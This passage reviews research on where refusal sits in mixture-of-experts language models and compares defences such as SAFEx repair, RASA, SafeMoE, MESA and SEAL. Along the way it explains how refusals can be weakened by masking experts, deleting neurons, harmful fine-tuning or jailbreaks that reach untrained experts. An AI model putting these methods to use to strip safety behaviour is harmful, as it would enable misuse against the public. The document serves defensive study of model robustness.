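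The unmasked model should have refused about equally often in both runs, so the gap between 24 and 34 shows how noisy the counts are. In the first run, 18 replies changed from refusing to answering and 8 changed the other way. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in thirteen. The second run's split, 15 to 3, would be much less likely by chance. Neither run had a random control. Still, if suppressing experts that prefer harmless text can weaken refusal, a drop in refusals does not by itself show that an expert is specialised for safety.

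*MESA*, a proposed defence presented at ICML, masks random experts as a control, alongside those ranked as safety-critical. The first version of *SAFEX* has neither this control nor a test of general ability. Its best evidence against this criticism is its comparison of selection methods, in which the stable experts mattered more for refusal than a slightly larger group of frequently used ones, though the stable experts' exact function is uncertain.

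SAFEx's claim that this weakness is specific to MoE models has less support. The researchers compared MoE and dense models only under jailbreaks and never masked a comparable part of a dense model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, show that refusal can be concentrated in dense models too. They used two pairs of dense models, each with a safety-trained model and a base model of the same architecture. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the base model and counted how many refusals transferred.

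The largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights from the safety-trained model into the base model produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Models of this kind have several times more feed-forward weights than attention weights, which probably explains part of the difference. Copying the feed-forward weights also made the base model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, so the transferred behaviour was partly indiscriminate.

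Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and added the most useful block at each step. The same block, roughly a third of the way through the network, came first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. This is weaker evidence for the second pair, where that block alone produced at most 2 refusals in 30. In the 100-prompt test on the first pair, it produced 13 refusals. Six blocks together produced 64, and adding the seventh reduced this to 61, so the effect of a block depends on which others are present. The same may be true of experts, in which case the 22-point drop in Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't measure the share of refusal that the 12 experts hold.

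These results also give SAFEx some support. If refusal depends mostly on feed-forward weights, experts are a sensible place to look for it. Refusal also looks more concentrated in SAFEx's results, where masking 0.2% of the experts removed nearly a quarter of refusals. In the dense model, the best block, a seventh of the feed-forward weights, restored 13% of refusals. But the tests differ, because one added weights to a model that doesn't refuse and the other removed experts from one that does. Testing whether routing makes refusal more fragile would require disabling equal shares of the feed-forward weights in an MoE model and a dense model with the same safety training, which none of these studies did.

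## What the findings mean for protecting open-weight models

If refusal depends on a small share of a model's parameters, anyone who has the weights can weaken it without fine-tuning, which takes training data and enough computing power to update the model. Meng and colleagues point out that finding a few experts or neurons to switch off takes only a record of the model's internal activity on some prompts.

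Users can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Some compress open models by deleting parts that contribute little to ordinary tasks, and these might include parts that matter mainly for harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning carries a similar risk. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained three MoE models on about 5,500 examples from a general instruction dataset. Afterward, the models routed harmful requests differently than the originals did and gave unsafe replies more often.

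### Three threats

A defence may have to deal with prompts, further training (with or without harmful intent) and direct weight changes, such as deleting neurons. Meng and colleagues measured all three threats in four models before adding any defence. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 5.8% of plain harmful prompts and 31.9% of jailbreaks. Deleting neurons in its routed experts barely changed the rate for plain prompts, which rose to 5.9%, but fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 53.2%. Fine-tuning also did more damage than deleting neurons in the other three models. Wu and colleagues reported much larger effects from disabling neurons, so these figures aren't an upper limit on the damage it can do. They suggest that a model can keep refusing after neurons are deleted and still lose its refusals after a small amount of training.

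### Repairing chosen experts

The conference version of *SAFEX* tries to repair the experts it identifies, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. One matrix in a Qwen3-30B-A3B expert is 2,048 by 768, so it has about 1.6 million entries. A rank-8 addition has 8 × (2,048 + 768) = 22,528 trainable numbers, about 1.4% as many.

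The researchers trained such additions for the control group alone, for the detection and control groups together, and for all experts, then combined the results by arithmetic on the weights. According to the *SAFEX* slides, adding a "safe" update strengthens refusal, and subtracting a "toxic" one suppresses unsafe replies. The idea behind subtraction is that moving the weights in the opposite direction from training on unsafe replies should make such replies less likely.

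*MESA* independently tested this repair. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the repair raised the share of safe replies from 43% to 64% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 75% to 96% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model's maths scores held up, but its score on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, fell from 75.6% to 61.0%, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 54.0% to 44.4%. These figures may underrate the original method. Another team left the method out of their comparison because its code was not public, and *MESA* describes it as adding updates, whereas the *SAFEX* abstract emphasises subtraction.

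That other team, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, proposed a repair called RASA. They paired each plain harmful request that the model refused with a jailbreak of the same request that it answered, and scored each expert like this:

$$\Delta = p(\text{expert runs on successful jailbreaks}) - p(\text{expert runs on refused requests})$$

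RASA picks the highest-scoring experts, about 10–15% of those in each layer. Like SAFEx, it calls its experts "safety-critical", but the two methods look for nearly opposite things. SAFEx's control group contains experts that are prominent when the model refuses and less so under jailbreaks. RASA looks for experts that become more active when a jailbreak works. In the earlier six-expert example, SAFEx put B in the control group, while RASA would be more likely to choose E, which was stable only for jailbreaks. In SAFEx's explanation, a jailbreak works by avoiding the experts that produce refusals, whereas in RASA's it works by reaching experts that never learned to refuse.

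RASA therefore alternates between two steps. It trains its chosen experts to refuse while the router stays frozen, then freezes the experts and trains the router to route a jailbreak more like the plain version of the same request. Before the repair, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies to 4–9% of prompts from three kinds of jailbreak. After training on a mixture of all three, the figure was 100% for each. General ability hardly changed, but the model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 5% to 24%.

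The repair often failed to carry over to jailbreaks outside the training data. When the Qwen model was trained only on persuasive rewordings, all its responses to those were harmless, but only 0% and 6% were harmless on the other two kinds of jailbreak, about the same as before training. Attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation are even harder to defend against. An extension of RASA designed for conversations raised the share of harmless results against one such attack from 20% to between 45% and 55%. Liang and colleagues designed RASA to defend against attackers who can only write prompts, and did not test it against further training.

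### Routing shortcuts

Liang and colleagues also warn that ordinary safety training can raise a model's scores without repairing the experts that jailbreaks reach. The router may instead learn to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse. If so, a new jailbreak could still reach the weak experts.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters on safety data, which made at least 99% of its replies to each kind of jailbreak harmless. They then forced the model to use its original routing while reading the prompt. The share of harmless replies fell to between 54% and 61%, so between half and three quarters of the gain disappeared. In the same test, the RASA model stayed at 94% or above.

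The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training. The experts in the ordinarily trained model had learned to work with a changed router, so restoring the old routing could disrupt them even if training had repaired them. RASA changes routing much less, so the test disrupts its model less. Still, anyone who relies on a safety score should check whether it holds up when routing changes.

As further proof that they found the right experts, Liang and colleagues report that returning those experts to their original weights cut the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. But most of the random experts had probably changed little or not at all, since RASA trains only the experts it selects. The test therefore shows where the repair is, but doesn't show where refusal was before it. Their comparison with training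 random experts is more useful, because that training damaged general ability and made the model refuse more harmless questions.

### Keeping routing in place

Kim and colleagues concentrate on fine-tuning. Their method, SafeMoE, penalises changes in how the model routes harmful requests, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{drift} = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

$P_i$ is the original model's router score for expert $i$, and $Q_i$ is the fine-tuned model's. If the original scores are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, swapping the first two gives a drift of 0.10, and reversing the order of all four gives 1.14. During fine-tuning, the method periodically pauses the main task and adjusts the model to reduce the average drift over 100 harmful requests.

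In one test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMoE to summarise dialogues on data in which one example in eleven was harmful. The share of unsafe replies rose from 0% to 62%, but only to 5% with the SafeMoE defence. SafeMoE was less effective on a database-query task, where 17% of replies were unsafe, compared with 64% without it. In a harsher test that used only harmful examples, it reduced unsafe replies from 67% to 4% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 84% to 7% in gpt-oss-20b. In the main tests, performance on the intended task was within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning in most cases, and training OLMoE took about 2% longer with SafeMoE.

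SafeMoE's premise is that refusal depends on harmful requests reaching the right experts. In the version of *SafeMoE* presented at ICLR in 2026, Kim, Song and colleagues support this by showing that restoring a fine-tuned model's original routing weights made it less harmful. But the penalty for changing router scores on harmful requests may protect more than routing, because those scores also depend on what attention and earlier layers compute. To keep the scores of all 64 experts per layer steady, a model must also preserve much of how it represents those requests. SafeMoE could therefore work even if refusal sits partly in attention.

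The method does little against jailbreak prompts. When Liang and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of harmless replies to the three kinds of jailbreak rose only from 4–9% to 8–13%. It also works only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies the penalty. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service or a careful user of an open model can do that, but an attacker with the weights can leave it out.

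### Spreading safety across experts

*MESA* accepts SAFEx's diagnosis and tries to give more experts a part in refusal, so that losing a few matters less. It ranks experts by how often they run on a mixture of safety and general data, and assigns each a cost for training it:

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

$f$ is the expert's percentile rank, from 0 for the busiest to 100 for the least used, and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 20$, the penalty is lowest for experts at rank 20. It is about 1.3 times as high for the busiest experts and about 23 times as high for those at rank 90. The researchers argue that the busiest experts have little left to learn about safety, while changing rarely used ones damages general ability most.

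*MESA* uses an optimisation method, optimal transport, to balance these costs against the model's existing routing pattern. It then trains the selected experts to refuse, and trains the router to use them on harmful requests without changing how it routes general requests.

The table compares the results with ordinary fine-tuning on safety data. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | MESA |
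|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Safe replies on WildJailbreak | 43.4% | 77.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GSM8K | 56.0% | 16.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Safe replies on WildJailbreak | 75.3% | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSM8K | 96.7% | 65.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MBPP+ | 75.6% | 62.4% | 69.4% |

MESA preserves ability much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but not completely. Besides the 6-point drop in programming, the Qwen model lost almost 5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Controlling the routing seems to matter more for preserving ability than choosing which experts to train. Without that control, training the selected experts and the router reduced the Qwen model's GSM8K score to 49.2%.

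When the researchers masked the experts that ran most often on safety data, MESA's models stayed safer in most tests than the original models and those with SAFEx's repair. This is direct evidence that MESA's training made refusal less dependent on those experts. According to the *MESA* slides, an attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routing succeeded on 15.4% of prompts after SAFEx's repair and on none after MESA. The attack also failed on every prompt after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, so the result supports training many experts rather than a few, but gives no particular support to MESA's way of choosing them.

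### Strengthening shared experts

Another way to protect refusal is to train it into shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router selects. Meng and colleagues did this with SEAL, which attaches LoRA adapters to the shared experts and trains the adapters on about 41,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The router, routed experts and attention stay unchanged. The adapters amount to 0.06% to 0.25% of a model's parameters.

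SEAL trains shared experts, which have the advantage of running on every token and so learning from every token. It does not assume that refusal already gathers there. Neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts were somewhat less common in shared experts than in routed experts, at 0.63 to 0.89 times the density. In Qwen1.5-MoE, SEAL++, a variant that tries to leave existing safety-related neurons alone, reduced the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training a similar number of parameters in routed experts reduced it only to 22.2%.

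The table gives attack success rates before and after SEAL. The last column gives the rates after the researchers also deleted neurons from the routed experts.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Harmful prompts after deleting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% to 15.6% | 66.4% to 57.5% | 86.9% to 74.3% | 39.4% to 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% to 8.5% | 70.1% to 46.8% | 94.1% to 86.5% | 74.2% to 13.8% |
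| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% to 2.4% | 53.6% to 33.8% | 77.8% to 48.9% | 48.0% to 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% to 1.1% | 31.9% to 24.0% | 53.2% to 47.1% | 5.9% to 13.2% |

The abstract's reduction of "up to 60%" is in percentage points and comes from DeepSeek-MoE-16B with neurons deleted. The relative reduction is 81%. The maximum loss of ability, given as 1.4%, is also in points. With SEAL++, GLM-4.7-Flash's average score on five ability tests fell from 61.5 to 60.1.

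Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is an exception. After the researchers deleted neurons from its routed experts, the model defended with SEAL answered more harmful prompts than the undefended one. Meng and colleagues suggest that its shared expert is too small to make up for the loss, and that training that expert may have disturbed the routed experts' contribution. SEAL also can't protect models without shared experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

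Training both the shared experts and three routed experts per layer gave the best protection against deleted neurons. With neurons deleted from both kinds of expert in Qwen1.5-MoE, this reduced the attack success rate to 4.8%, compared with 16.6% after training only the shared experts and 25.9% after training only the routed experts.

### If routing is a poor guide to refusal

If routing mostly follows topic and style, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the case for SAFEx's repair would weaken most, because it uses differences in routing to decide which few experts to change. RASA would also lose much of its rationale. The experts it selected in OLMoE were almost all in early layers, mainly because routing there varied a lot between batches of prompts. That pattern, together with the poor transfer between kinds of jailbreak, suggests that RASA may partly be training refusal into whichever experts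 handle a particular style of prompt, which can still help against that style.

MESA and SEAL depend less on finding where refusal originally sat, and neither needs it to have been in experts. MESA uses routing mainly to identify experts that can be safely retrained, and SEAL adds a new contribution that runs whatever the router does. Both leave attention unchanged, however, so they could miss weaknesses there. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* notes that nobody had measured how much of refusal comes from experts and how much from attention. Until someone measures this, developers can't know how much of refusal these defences cover.

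None of the methods can guarantee much protection against someone who holds the weights. Meng and colleagues describe SEAL as offering "resilience rather than integrity", meaning that it may keep a modified model safer but can't prevent the modification. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the attack success rate was still between 34% and 88% across the four models and both variants of SEAL. The team releases its defences as separate files that users can merge into existing models, so a user who doesn't want the protection can leave it out. A developer who builds the defence in before release still can't stop others from training the model later.

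The methods are more useful to people who want to keep a model's refusals. A hospital or software company that fine-tunes an open model could use SafeMoE's penalty to reduce accidental damage to the refusals, and a developer could use MESA or SEAL to make jailbreaks harder before release. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should still assume that someone will deliberately remove the refusals, and judge the risk of misuse by what the model can do without them.
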